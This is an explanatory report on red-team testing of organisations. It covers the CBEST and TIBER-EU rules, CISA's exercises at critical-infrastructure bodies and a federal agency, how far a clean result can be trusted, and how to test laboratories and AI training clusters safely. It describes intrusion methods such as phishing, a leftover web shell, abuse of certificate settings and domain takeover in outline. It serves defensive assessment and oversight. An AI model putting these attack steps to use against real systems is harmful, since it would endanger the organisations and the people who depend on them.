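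Some goals are too dangerous to carry out in full. For these, the Bank of England lets testers get into a position to do the damage and then stop. The firm learns that an attacker could get that far, but not how well it would cope with the damage.

An organisation can make its results look better by leaving its weakest systems out of the scope. Under CBEST, testers who suspect this must tell the regulator. Under TIBER-EU, the firm should explain in writing why it has left out any critical function. Even an organisation acting in good faith may have to leave out an important system if a supplier runs it and the contract doesn't permit testing. The ECB recommends writing that permission into future contracts.

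In the American case, the organisation gave the testers new targets during the exercise. Its insiders first gave them the parts of the network that held sensitive business systems. They then asked the testers to target the computers that administrators use to manage sensitive networks, and networks that included operational technology. After the testers took over the administrators' computers, the insiders gave them four more parts of the network to try, one of which contained the operational technology.

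### Studying the target and its likely attackers

Before the testers attack, analysts gather threat intelligence, which is information about who might attack the organisation, how those attackers work and what they could find out about it. CBEST and TIBER-EU require an outside company to do this. The company looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the organisation's own, and revealing posts by staff on social media.

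The company turns all this into a report with scenarios for the testers. The ECB asks for at least three, covering an attack that stops a service, one that corrupts data and one that steals it. One of the three may go beyond what known attackers have done. That could be useful to an AI developer, since few public cases of stolen model weights exist to base a scenario on.

The researchers have only a few weeks and must obey the law, whereas a state attacker can spend months and bribe people. To make up for this, the organisation can tell them things that a patient attacker would eventually have discovered, such as how its main systems are connected. The Bank of England tells the researchers to avoid direct contact with the target where they can, because probing the network too openly could alert the organisation's security operations centre before the test begins.

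CISA's testers researched the organisation's network, defensive tools and employees themselves, and picked out staff who were likely to deal with outsiders. They missed one technical control, which later blocked their first attempt to get in.

### Permission and rules of engagement

Breaking into someone's computer is normally a crime, so testers must first make sure they have permission for every system in scope. Without it, they could break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. A CBEST test can't go past the hiring stage until the firm has confirmed to its regulator that the contracts are in place.

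An organisation can't authorise everything testers might want to do, because it doesn't own its suppliers' computers and its employees have rights of their own. The ECB tells firms to get legal advice before testers collect employees' account details or send someone into the building under a false identity. It also expects the contract to forbid destroying equipment, making uncontrolled changes to data, attacking systems outside the scope, and threatening, blackmailing or bribing staff.

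Because bribery is banned, a test can't show whether a researcher would sell access, but it can show how much damage that researcher could do. The Bank of England wants every CBEST test to consider a malicious insider, and suggests using a real employee's profile and a working company device to make the simulation convincing.

The testers then write a detailed plan, which includes the rules of engagement. Under TIBER-EU, the plan covers the methods they may and may not use, how far they may go in deceiving staff, the timetable, whom to call if something goes wrong, and what help they may need. The organisation's insiders and the authority approve it. The ECB tells testers not to treat the plan as a script, because real attackers change course when something fails, but any change to it needs fresh approval.

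The contract should also cover the testers' own security. During a test, their servers collect the organisation's passwords and a record of its weaknesses, and an attacker might find those servers easier to break into than the organisation's own. CISA's team encrypted the data it moved and required a second login step to access the data it stored.

### The few insiders who know

A small group at the organisation knows about the test and manages it. The Bank of England calls this the control group, the ECB calls it the control team, and CISA calls its members trusted agents. No one else is told, because security staff who know about a test will be more alert than usual, as the European Commission points out. The group uses a code name for the project so that a misdirected email does not reveal the test.

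The group should include people at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. If the SOC finds the testers and takes them for criminals, its report will reach one of these people, who can prevent a call to the police or an unnecessary shutdown.

In the CISA exercise, the testers had taken over a server that managed many other systems. Defenders noticed that someone was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. The trusted agents then confirmed that this was part of the test. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut the server down, and hundreds of systems would have stopped working. The exercise therefore showed that the defenders could spot the intrusion, but it did not show whether anyone would have agreed to such a disruptive shutdown.

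Staff who have heard about the test might mistake a real intruder for a tester, which would be worse than mistaking a tester for an intruder. To tell the two apart, the insiders need a full and current record of what the testers are doing, which is one reason TIBER-EU testers log all their actions. If they find a real intruder, they can suspend the test.

Testers can also be left uninformed. CISA's testers kept access to the administrators' computers for several weeks, hoping that someone would move one to a more sensitive network. Then they lost access, and no one told them why. They did not know whether the computers had never moved or could no longer reach the testers' servers from the new network.

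### Stopping the test and reporting urgent flaws

Even a careful tester can crash a system or expose private data. Under CBEST and TIBER-EU, the insiders can halt the test at any time if they fear damage. The testers must give contact details for their whole team so that the insiders can reach them quickly. The ECB tells firms to check beforehand that they can restore the systems in scope from backups. During the attack, the testers meet the insiders and the authority's test manager at least once a week, and the ECB also recommends daily contact.

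Testers face a harder decision when they find a flaw that a real attacker could use the same day. Keeping quiet leaves the organisation exposed, but reporting the flaw may prompt the defenders to fix it and start looking for intruders, which spoils the test. When researchers find a serious flaw during the threat intelligence phase, the Bank of England allows the firm to repair it straight away and the testers to act later as though it were still there.

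CISA's testers faced this choice as soon as they got in. They had found a web shell that someone had left on a web server before the exercise. A web shell is a small program that lets anyone who can reach it run commands on the server. The testers used it to enter and immediately told the trusted agents. CISA also sent the organisation an official notice about the web shell and the old, unpatched software on the same server. The defenders began to hunt for intruders only after this notice. Notifying the organisation was right, since any criminal could have used the same entrance, but it means nobody knows how long the testers would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

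### Getting in, moving around and reaching the goal

In their first attack, CISA's testers emailed tailored messages to 13 people. One replied and ran two malicious files, but the organisation's security software stopped the files from giving the testers access. The software also raised an alert, which could have warned the defenders early that someone was targeting their staff, but they neither read it nor acted on it.

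The testers then searched the organisation's public-facing systems and found the web shell. The web server was in a zone between the internet and the internal network, but the zone was poorly separated from the internal network. The testers found login keys and a readable password on a shared drive and used them to get further into the network. Within a week they had moved to several servers and hidden a way back into four of them, using a different method each time so that finding one would not reveal the others. About two weeks after getting in, they controlled a server that checks logins for the Windows part of the network, which let them move to nearly any Windows computer in the organisation.

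The defenders had several chances to notice the testers. Traffic was crossing from the public-facing zone to the internal network, an ordinary account was being used to look up details of users and computers across the organisation, and there was unusual activity on administrators' accounts. But the organisation relied heavily on security software on individual computers and had never properly set up tools to monitor traffic between networks. Some older machines had no security software at all, and the testers stayed on them undetected throughout the exercise.

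After CISA's notice, the defenders did better. They took the affected website off the public internet but left its server running. A week later they worked out that someone had used the web shell to reach the internal network, and declared an incident. Over the next few weeks they removed the testers from all but four computers and delayed their access to many of the sensitive systems. They did most of this on the Linux servers and didn't notice the testers' main activity on the Windows side.

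Eventually the testers and trusted agents told the defenders to stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw. This let the testers try the remaining goals in the time left. They reached a database that collects readings from physical equipment, and a screen that shows the equipment's status and alarms. They didn't explore the screen further because time was running out. They never found a way into the network the equipment was on.

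CBEST and TIBER-EU let the insiders give testers similar help, which both call a "leg-up". If the testers can't get past the first barrier, the insiders may give them an employee's account so that they can test the next one. The ECB doesn't allow the insiders to hand over the goal itself or switch off a security control. Each leg-up is recorded, and readers of the report need to know about it because it affects what the results show. After the defenders in the American case stood down, for example, the testers' successes could still reveal weak systems, but not whether the defenders would have stopped the attack.

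### Provoking a response

Testers who stay hidden can't learn much about how staff handle an attack they have noticed. In the last part of its exercise, CISA's team therefore staged 13 events that should have set off a reaction. These are some of them:

| What the testers did | What the organisation reported |
|---|---|
| Sent fake sensitive data to an outside computer | A filter probably blocked the first attempt. The second worked, and the organisation blocked the destination hours later |
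| Created accounts with the highest administrator rights | Nobody noticed, because the alert for this was switched off |
| Locked several administrators out of their accounts | The accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically, and no one was seen to respond |
| Used a top administrator's account to run programs on other computers | No response identified |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a server that checks logins | Security software removed it |
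| Ran fake ransomware on employees' computers | Two of nine users reported it, and defensive staff then found every affected computer |

In the ransomware event, five of the nine users probably just restarted their computers. One kept closing the program and carried on working. The security staff responded well once they knew, so the organisation's main problem here was getting employees to tell them.

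These results are less certain than they look because the testers couldn't see everything the organisation did and had no independent group inside it to judge the responses. "No response identified" could mean that the defenders missed the event, or that they noticed it but nobody recorded that they had. An observer in the SOC could have found out which was true, provided they didn't reveal the test to the defenders.

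### Reviewing the attack with the defenders

When the attack is over, the insiders tell the defenders about it. Under TIBER-EU, the testers then have four weeks to write up what they did. The defenders use that report to write their own, matching each of the testers' actions with what they saw and did at the time. Their report is due within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

The two teams then review the attack together step by step. If the testers copied a password file and the SOC has no record of it, the teams can work out whether the monitoring tools missed it or an analyst dismissed the alert. These faults need different fixes, and the testers' report alone is often not enough to tell them apart. The review is much less useful if the organisation deletes its logs after a month, because the records of the initial break-in will be gone.

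The teams also run a joint exercise, called purple teaming, in which they try other attacks or finish ones the testers had no time for. The European Central Bank made this exercise compulsory when it revised the method, according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

### Writing a report that managers can use

Under CBEST, the testers usually deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. It has one summary for the board, another for technical leaders, and a detailed account of how far the testers got in each scenario. In a meeting with the firm and the regulator, the testers also say what they think they could have done with more time and money. This assessment is useful to an organisation worried about state attackers, because a few testers working for 14 weeks can do much less than an OC5 operation.

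Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU gives a pass or fail. This reduces the temptation to cheat, but a bad report can still embarrass the managers who are paying the testers to write it. The Bank of England requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has pressured them or altered the findings, but testers may hesitate to report a customer they want to work for again.

A full report would also be very useful to an attacker, so firms remove computer names, staff names and other technical details before they send it to the regulator. The Bank warns them not to remove more than necessary. If an organisation removes too much, the regulator cannot judge whether the planned repairs will work.

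CISA wrote its public advisory with the organisation. The findings include technical faults, such as login keys without passwords and the weak barrier between networks. They also include managers' decision to accept the risk of outdated software on the web server after the organisation's own security team had warned them about it. A list of software flaws would not have included this decision, and replacing one server would not stop managers from making the same mistake again.

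### Cleaning up and testing the repairs

After the review, the testers and defenders remove whatever the testers left behind, including hidden programs, and change the passwords and keys that the testers obtained. The ECB warns that later restoring a backup made during the test could bring the testers' programs back.

The web shell in the American case shows why this matters, because someone who was supposed to be helping had apparently left an entrance that anyone could use. CISA's summary says it came from a third party's earlier security assessment, but the fuller account is less definite. The organisation had invited outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems, and its defenders, who hadn't known about the web shell, believed one of these outsiders had probably left it.

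The organisation also has to repair the weaknesses. Under CBEST, the firm writes a repair plan, agrees it with the regulator and reports on its progress. The regulator follows the work for six to twelve months or longer, and the firm officially confirms when each repair is finished. This confirmation is weaker evidence that a repair works than a retest, in which testers try the same attack again.

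A retest can be very small. When CISA's testers created the administrator accounts and nobody noticed, they and the trusted agents found that the alert was switched off. The organisation turned it on, the testers created another account, and a trusted agent sent them a screenshot of the alert. This confirmed that the repair had worked without waiting for the next full exercise, which might be three years away.

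The organisation had been less careful with the web server. Before CISA arrived, an outsider had broken in through the outdated software, which persuaded managers to support a fix. The security team put a filter in front of the server that could block such attacks, but set it only to monitor traffic. Nobody properly checked whether it worked. Repeating the outsider's attack would have shown the team that the filter was letting it through.

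## What red teams found at critical infrastructure organisations, and what a result proves

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (advisory AA26-237A), which describes two red-team exercises it ran at the same time. Organisation A belongs to the government services and facilities sector, and Organisation B runs water and wastewater systems. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the testers used nearly identical methods on both. They took full control of both organisations' Windows domains. A domain is a group of computers and accounts under central management, so whoever controls it can log in to almost any of those computers as almost any user. Organisation B's security operations centre (SOC) caught the first intrusions within minutes, while Organisation A's caught nothing.

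### The attack on each organisation

Organisation A had a web application that still accepted its default passwords. The testers used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, which gave them access to four workstations (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026).

Two careless settings then let the testers take over the domain. Any ordinary user could add up to ten computers to the network, and the service that issued login certificates would issue one in somebody else's name. The testers registered a computer, requested certificates for privileged accounts and logged in as those accounts, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). They found readable passwords in files and cloud access keys that never expired, and they reached three sensitive business systems.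 In the cloud, they took over an application that had permission to read staff email and used it to check whether the SOC had noticed them. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers also recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the SOC's own workstations.

Organisation A's security software raised alerts about the testers, but rated them medium and low. Ordinary business activity was setting off thousands of false alarms, many of them rated higher. The organisation also ran several security operations centres (SOCs) on different security products, and staff in one could not see what the others saw. Analysts once discussed an alert about a server the testers had used, but closed it as a false alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it did.

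Hiring more analysts may do little about this kind of overload. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and can examine 300, starting with the most severe. If 1,000 false alarms outrank the one real alert, the analysts won't reach it, even with twice the staff. If the SOC adjusts its software to stop nine in ten of the false alarms, about 300 alerts will remain, and the existing staff will reach the real one.

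At Organisation B, three employees opened the testers' emails. Each time, the security software raised a medium-rated alert because a program had loaded an unexpected file. The SOC took 10, 2 and 20 minutes to cut the three workstations off the network (ComplianceHub, 2026). Staff then wiped and reinstalled the machines.

The testers now had no way in, so CISA switched to assumed breach, and its trusted agents ran the testers' program on an ordinary computer. From there the testers found a readable password in a configuration file. It belonged to an account with extensive rights over a server that checks logins, and it gave them control of the whole domain. They also reached a gateway computer that leads to the operational technology. That computer could not connect out to the internet, so their program could not contact them, and the SOC quarantined it. They never entered the systems that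 run the water equipment. In the cloud, the SOC blocked one account they were using, but they still gained control of an application that could read and send email for every employee.

### What the comparison isolates

After a single exercise, it is unclear whether the defenders were poor or the testers were unusually good. Here the same agency attacked both organisations at the same time with similar methods, so the attackers' skill explains little of the difference. Medium-rated alerts reached both SOCs, so a lack of alarms doesn't explain it either, and the organisations differed in what people did after an alert arrived.

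The phishing emails came from an internal address at Organisation A and from outside at Organisation B. This difference could explain why more people fell for them at A, but it probably matters less for detection, because the program that ran on the workstation, not the email, triggered the alerts at B.

The comparison can't show which of Organisation A's problems caused its poor result. It had too many false alarms, several SOCs that couldn't see each other's alerts, no procedure for escalating a suspicion, and analysts with little authority to act. Fixing one of these might have been enough, or it might have been necessary to fix them all. In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That goes beyond the evidence, because having separate security products with no shared view is partly a problem with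 tools.

Two organisations can't represent two sectors, though the headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, could suggest that they do. ComplianceHub goes further and contrasts a heavily audited government agency with a chronically under-resourced water utility. But CISA did not identify either organisation, and the government services sector includes state and local bodies as well as federal ones. Nobody outside the exercise knows how often auditors visited the government organisation or how much money the water organisation had.

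Both organisations had also asked for the test, according to GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond*. Organisations that ask CISA for a test may care more about security than most, or they may already suspect a problem.

Losing the domain also means something different in each case. Organisation A lost its domain to outsiders, while Organisation B lost its domain to testers whom insiders had let back in after the SOC threw them out. B's result shows what a dishonest employee or an outsider with a better-disguised program could do, but leaves open whether CISA's testers would ever have got in unaided.

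### Two earlier exercises

CISA (2023) described a 2022 exercise at a large organisation with sites across the United States and what it called a mature cyber posture. The testers tricked employees at two sites into giving them access to workstations, and later got into a third computer the same way. From there they moved to a misconfigured server, took over the domain and used forged logins to move between sites. The defenders noticed none of this, even when the testers tried to provoke a reaction.

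The testers still did not reach every target. A second login step kept them out of one sensitive business system even though they controlled the domain. This suggests that an organisation can protect an especially valuable server even after attackers take over the network around it. They had a workable plan for getting into another sensitive system, but the exercise ended before they could carry it out.

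The SILENTSHIELD exercise had a harsher design. US law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without warning them or asking permission, and in 2023 it did this at a large civilian agency (CISA, 2024). The testers imitated a state's hackers for about five months, then told the agency's security operations centre about the exercise and spent three months helping it to improve.

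The testers got in by two separate routes. They used a known flaw in a web server's software to reach and take over a whole group of Solaris servers, but could not cross into the Windows network without Windows passwords. They got into that network by phishing one employee. On a shared drive they found a file of passwords left behind by a former employee, including those for two powerful accounts that had kept the same passwords for over eight years. These accounts gave them access to the whole domain. They then reached a computer at another federal organisation through a third organisation whose network connected to both. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because no single organisation owns the whole path. An institute that shares a platform with partners has the same difficulty.

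| Exercise | Design | What the testers reached | What the defenders noticed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A (published 2026) | On request, covert | Whole domain, three sensitive systems, staff email | Alerts arrived but nobody acted on them | Factory-set passwords and unsafe certificate settings; false alarms; SOCs with no shared view |
| Organisation B (published 2026) | On request, covert, then assumed breach | Whole domain, sensitive systems, staff email; not the water equipment | First three intrusions, isolated in 2 to 20 minutes, and some later activity | A readable password for a powerful account |
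| Large organisation with mature security (2022) | Covert, then attempts to provoke a response | Whole domain at several sites; a second login step protected one target and time ran out on another | Nothing | A misconfigured server; CISA advised monitoring for unusual activity |
| Federal agency, SILENTSHIELD (2023) | No notice; about five months covert, three months joint work | Whole domain, all Solaris servers, a partner's computer | Scattered signs that nobody put together | An unpatched server, old passwords, divided teams |

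The testers took over the domain in every exercise, mostly through passwords and settings that the organisation could have fixed cheaply. ComplianceHub points out that nothing in the 2026 attacks required a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Still, four exercises are too few to give a good estimate of how many organisations are this weak. Three of the four organisations were probably volunteers. CISA also decides which exercises to write up, and one in which the testers made no progress would make a less useful advisory.

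### Measuring how quickly defenders notice

Organisation B's isolation times of 2 to 20 minutes are the most impressive figures in any of these exercises, but whether they are fast enough depends on the attacker's speed. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, a specialist at the security company Elastic cited his company's finding that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Two of B's three isolations took longer than that. Elastic sells defensive software, so it has an interest in making attackers sound fast, and an average can't show how quickly any one attack will move. Still, if a SOC takes 20 minutes to isolate a computer, the intruder may already have reached a second one.

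"Detection time" can refer to several different measurements. One runs from the attacker's first action to the first alert, another from the alert to when a person looks at it, and a third from then until someone cuts the attacker off. At Organisation A, there were alerts and analysts discussed one of them, but nobody cut the testers off, so the third interval never ended. A report that gives only one figure should state its start and end points, or readers may mistake a quick alert for a quick response.

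SILENTSHIELD shows how hard it can be to decide whether anyone detected an attack. CISA states that the testers remained undetected throughout the covert phase, but many people at the tested agency had seen part of the attack, and nobody had put the parts together. Security software quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing file, and staff did not always check those alerts. Administrators of the Solaris servers noticed odd behaviour and spent weeks investigating it without the SOC knowing, while the testers watched them and reinstalled their hidden program somewhere else. The agency's forensic staff wrote a report on the Solaris break-in, but it covered only how the testers got in, not how far they went.

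Average detection times can hide missed intrusions. Suppose testers stage ten intrusions, and a SOC catches four after ten minutes each and misses the other six. The average time to detection is ten minutes, because the missed intrusions have no detection time. Reporting that the SOC caught 40 percent within an hour is more honest. SILENTSHIELD's five months can also mislead, because it is how long the testers waited before telling the SOC. They might have stayed hidden much longer.

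An organisation that discovers an intruder late also needs records of what happened earlier. The federal agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the time the testers revealed themselves, those logs would have lost at least the first two months of the attack. The current baseline for American federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). That would have covered the whole covert phase if the agency had recorded the right events and nobody had tampered with the logs. CISA's testers deliberately left the logs alone, but real intruders often delete them.

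### What a clean result proves

If CISA had ended the test when Organisation B's SOC cut off the testers, its report would have described three phishing attempts and three quick responses, which would have looked like a very good result. The password that gave the testers control of the whole domain would still have been in a readable file.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how likely a weakness was before the test and how good the testers are at finding one. Suppose an institute hires testers to look for a way to its unpublished virus sequences. Its managers think there is a 50 percent chance that a path exists that the attacker they are worried about could follow. If there is one, the testers have a 70 percent chance of finding it.

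Out of 100 institutes in this position, 50 have a usable path. The testers find it at 35 of them and miss it at 15. Those 15 get a clean report, as do the 50 institutes without a path. The chance that an institute with a clean report has a path is therefore 15 in 65, or 23 percent.

Weaker testers, who find an existing path only 30 percent of the time, give a clean report to 35 of the 50 vulnerable institutes and to all 50 safe ones. The chance that an institute with a clean report has a path is 35 in 85, or 41 percent. The managers put the chance at 50 percent before the test, so they learned very little from the result.

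If p is the chance before the test that a usable path exists, and d is the chance that the testers find it if it does, the chance that a path exists after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

| Chance of a path before the test | Testers find it 70% of the time | 30% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 23% | 41% | 47% |
| 90% | 73% | 86% | 89% |

Most organisations should probably start by putting the chance that a path exists well above 50 percent. CISA's testers took over the domain in all four exercises in the earlier table, and they also controlled the server that checks logins at the organisation described in CISA's November 2024 advisory. Control of the domain doesn't always lead to the most valuable system, as the 2022 exercise showed. But an organisation with no reason to think it is better protected than these might start at 90 percent.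 Even a clean report from good testers would then leave a 73 percent chance that a path exists.

Estimating d is harder because nobody knows how many paths testers miss. An organisation could plant some realistic weaknesses and count how many the testers find, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones. It can at least ask what would have caused the testers to miss something. In the 2022 exercise, they ran out of time before reaching the second system, and a reader who didn't know why they had not reached it might wrongly conclude that it was secure. Scope matters just as much. If SILENTSHIELD had covered only the attack through the Solaris servers, CISA would have reported no way into the Windows network, which the testers actually entered with one phishing email.

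Repeating the test helps if the new testers can find what the old ones missed. Suppose two teams each have a 70 percent chance of finding a path if one exists, and a miss by one team does not make a miss by the other more likely. Two clean results then lower the probability that the institute has such a path from 50 percent to 8 percent. If the second team would miss exactly the same paths as the first, the probability stays at 23 percent, the level after one clean result, no matter how many times the second team tests.

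Defenders can also get used to one set of testers. The organisation tested in SILENTSHIELD had internal red teams, which its defenders were accustomed to catching. CISA's testers used different methods and evaded nearly all of the detections. The defenders' success against their colleagues had not shown that they could recognise an attacker.

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a clean result. If the testers copied the marker file, a path to it existed on that day for people with their skills and whatever help they received. The result doesn't show whether anyone else will try that path or how many other paths exist. The federal agency, for example, could have repaired its web server and still lost control of its domain through the phishing email.

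### What a short test can reveal about state attackers

A commercial test usually involves a few people working for several weeks, which is far short of the state operations that RAND grades OC4 and OC5. A state can look for flaws that nobody else knows about or wait months for an administrator to make a mistake, and testers on a short deadline can't do much of this.

The same clean report should therefore reassure an organisation about some attackers much more than others. For a criminal gang, the invented institute might reasonably use the figures above, a 50 percent chance beforehand that a usable path exists and testers who would find 70 percent of such paths. A clean report then lowers the chance to 23 percent. A state can use far more paths, so the chance beforehand may be 90 percent, and the testers might find such a path only 10 percent of the time. The clean report then lowers the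 chance only to 89 percent. These numbers are guesses, but a clean report will barely change the estimate for a state attacker as long as the testers are unlikely to find such a path. Managers who present a clean commercial test as evidence that a foreign intelligence service couldn't get in are claiming something the test could not have shown.

A bad result also applies to states, because if a handful of testers can take over a network using a factory-set password, a state can too. Even in SILENTSHIELD, which was designed to imitate a state attacker, most of the results came from a known software flaw, a phishing email and old passwords. A cheap test can therefore rule out that an institute is ready for a state attacker, but it can't confirm it.

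The organisation can make up for part of the difference by giving testers access that a state would have spent money to get. In an assumed-breach test, they start with the foothold that a bribed employee might provide. CISA switched to this approach at Organisation B and learned far more after the switch than before it. Testers who start inside can spend all their time on the barriers around the most valuable system, which makes them more likely to find any gap. A clean result from such a test is stronger evidence of security, but only for those inner barriers.

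### Whether testing reduces break-ins

The case for testing rests mostly on the weaknesses it uncovers. There is much less evidence that tested organisations later suffer fewer break-ins. After SILENTSHIELD, the federal agency removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which are accounts that programs use instead of people. It also changed over 85 percent of the passwords on such accounts and rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch. CISA reports that the defenders responded measurably faster to known methods of attack, too. These improvements ought to make a break-in harder, but nobody has measured whether they reduced the number of break-ins.

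Finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation if an attacker exploits it before it is fixed. As soon as SILENTSHIELD's testers were inside, they told their contacts at the agency about the unpatched web server. The agency took over two weeks to install an available update. In the meantime, code for exploiting the flaw became public, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it, though CISA doesn't specify whether this happened at the agency. A test can also make an organisation less secure, as the web shell in CISA's 2024 case probably did.

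Comparing organisations that test with those that don't would be misleading. In the British government survey, universities were far more likely than businesses to have run a penetration test in the past year, and also far more likely to have identified a breach or attack. This is probably because organisations under frequent attack buy more tests, and those with better monitoring detect more breaches and attacks.

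A fair study would choose at random which organisations to test first and would measure break-ins the same way in both groups. It would also have to be large. If 4 percent of organisations suffer a serious break-in each year and testing halves that, a one-year study would need about 1,100 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting an effect on rarer events, such as the theft of a pathogen or an advanced model's weights, would require many more.

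There are far fewer than 2,200 developers of advanced AI models, so nobody will run this study on them. They will have to rely on evidence from other industries and on results they can measure themselves, such as whether their SOC catches the next red team and how much sooner.

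## Testing working laboratories and AI systems without causing harm

In two of CISA's exercises, the testers got close to the computers that run physical equipment but never operated the equipment. A high-containment laboratory may also need to know whether an intruder could operate its equipment, for example by stopping the exhaust fans. The simplest test is to try stopping them, but doing so while people are handling a dangerous virus could cause the accident that the laboratory wants to prevent.

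### How a routine test can break something

A vulnerability scan sends each computer on a list a series of requests, some of them deliberately odd, and uses the replies to identify the software it is running. Office computers normally handle these requests, but the controller for a laboratory fan may be a small, old computer whose software can handle only a few kinds of message, and an unexpected one can make it freeze or restart. Depending on the system's design, the fan may then keep its last speed, or it may stop while another fan keeps blowing air into the room, which could push air out through the gaps.

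Scans can also ruin research. If a scan makes the computer attached to a DNA sequencer restart, the laboratory may lose a day's run and a sample it can't replace. An incubator that restarts with the wrong temperature setting could kill a cell culture overnight, and staff might not connect the loss with the test.

Testers can cause trouble without touching any equipment. In one exercise, CISA's team locked several administrators out of their accounts to see who would react. At a laboratory, a person locked out this way might be the engineer who responds to airflow alarms.

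A training run is often the most fragile thing at an AI developer. Thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so one failed machine can hold up all the others. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished weights. Suppose 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, and the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours. If testers crash the run, they destroy an hour and a half of work on average. If restarting takes another hour, the crash wastes about $50,000 of chip time.

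That is a small sum next to the cost of training a leading model. Testers who accidentally alter the training data could do more damage, because the run would continue and the change might go unnoticed. But a developer can reasonably accept some risk of an interrupted run, while a laboratory can't accept a similar risk to people working inside its containment area.

### Testing the fans without stopping them

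Testers can begin by connecting a device that receives a copy of the network's traffic and sends nothing itself. Over a week or two, they learn which computers send commands to the fan controllers and whether those commands require a password. They won't see a device that sends nothing during that time, such as a backup controller that acts only in an emergency, and they won't know whether an attacker could use the weaknesses they find.

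They can find that out by attacking a copy. The laboratory buys a controller of the same model, loads the same software and settings, and puts it on a bench with no fan attached. The testers can then crash it as often as they like. An AI developer can build a small cluster for the same purpose. However, a copy never quite matches the original. An engineer may have changed a setting on the real controller years ago without writing it down, and a fault that appears only with thousands of machines may not appear on a cluster of 20.

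An assumed-breach test can cover the route to the controller. The laboratory gives the testers an ordinary employee's computer, and they try to reach a machine that can send commands to the controller. They stop once they reach it, so the fans keep running. If they succeed, and the copy of the controller on the bench accepted commands from such a machine, an intruder could probably stop the real fans. Like any assumed-breach test, this one does not cover how an intruder would first get into the network.

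High-containment laboratories also close from time to time for maintenance, after staff have locked away the pathogens and decontaminated the rooms. Testers can then attack the real controllers and see how the fans respond. This is the most convincing test of the equipment, but it may be possible only once a year, for a few days. Staff also know about the test, so it shows little about whether the security operations centre (SOC) would notice a real attack. Engineers must check the airflow again before work resumes. An AI developer has more opportunities, because it can test new machines before they join a cluster.

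To simulate theft, testers can copy a harmless marker file instead of model weights or sequence data, provided it is realistic enough to trigger the same controls. A developer could use a terabyte of random numbers, which takes nearly three hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second and gives the security operations centre time to notice. A laboratory could use the published genome of a harmless virus, so that filters for genetic code can detect it. Copying either file doesn't show whether a thief could use the real one, which matters if the real file is encrypted. If the marker is stored beside the real file with the same permissions, testers who can read the marker can also read the real file, so the organisation needs a record of everything they open.

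### A simulated attack on a vaccine company

In a table-top exercise, people hear about a simulated attack as it unfolds and say what they would do. Nobody touches a working system, so nothing can break. The exercise tests the decisions people make after an attack, which computer tests often leave out.

*Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day exercise that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held in May 2023 with the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC). BIO-ISAC warns companies and laboratories that work with biology about digital threats. Several dozen people from public health, policy, cybersecurity, science and law took part.

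In the story, Nipah virus is spreading across the United States, and a fictional company called Vivalife Therapeutics has just won emergency approval for a vaccine. The organisers told the story in six stages:

1. A rumour spreads online that the vaccine damages the lungs of Hispanic people.
2. Leaked documents appear to show that Vivalife hid data supporting the rumour. BIO-ISAC then announces a flaw that lets attackers alter the output of a DNA sequencer, and Vivalife used that model.
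3. The regulator pauses the vaccine, and leaked emails make the company look worse.
4. Vivalife's own analysis seems to confirm the leaked documents, and it hires outside investigators.
5. The investigators find signs of a break-in, and the case goes to the FBI.
6. The FBI confirms that hackers altered the company's databases and email servers. Vaccination resumes slowly, and a foreign company announces a rival vaccine.

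Most participants failed to recognise the cyberattack before the fifth stage. Nearly every group also fell for a false clue, treating the flaw as a major reason for the pause although nothing in the story showed that anyone had tampered with Vivalife's own sequencers. Many people wanted vaccinations to stop at once. Participants then struggled to think of a test that would show whether the company's data could be trusted again, and they could not agree who was responsible for the security of laboratory equipment. Many thought a smaller company might have gone out of business.

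The reaction to the sequencer flaw is probably the most useful finding, because the organisers based the flaw on real ones in Illumina sequencing machines, announced a month earlier. The reaction suggests that officials could halt a good vaccine because of a weakness that nobody had exploited. A laboratory could prepare by deciding how it would prove its results were sound, for instance by keeping samples for another laboratory to sequence again.

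The exercise is weaker evidence of how well people would handle a real attack. The participants' decisions didn't change the story, and the organisers didn't score them against any objectives, so nobody learned whether a different response would have worked. The organisers also wrote side plots to confuse the participants, which makes it less surprising that they missed the attack. Some participants were recruited because they had shown an interest in the subject, so the rest of the industry may be less prepared. BIO-ISAC helped run the exercise, and one of the recommendations was to expand BIO-ISAC's work.

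### The risks that testers bring with them

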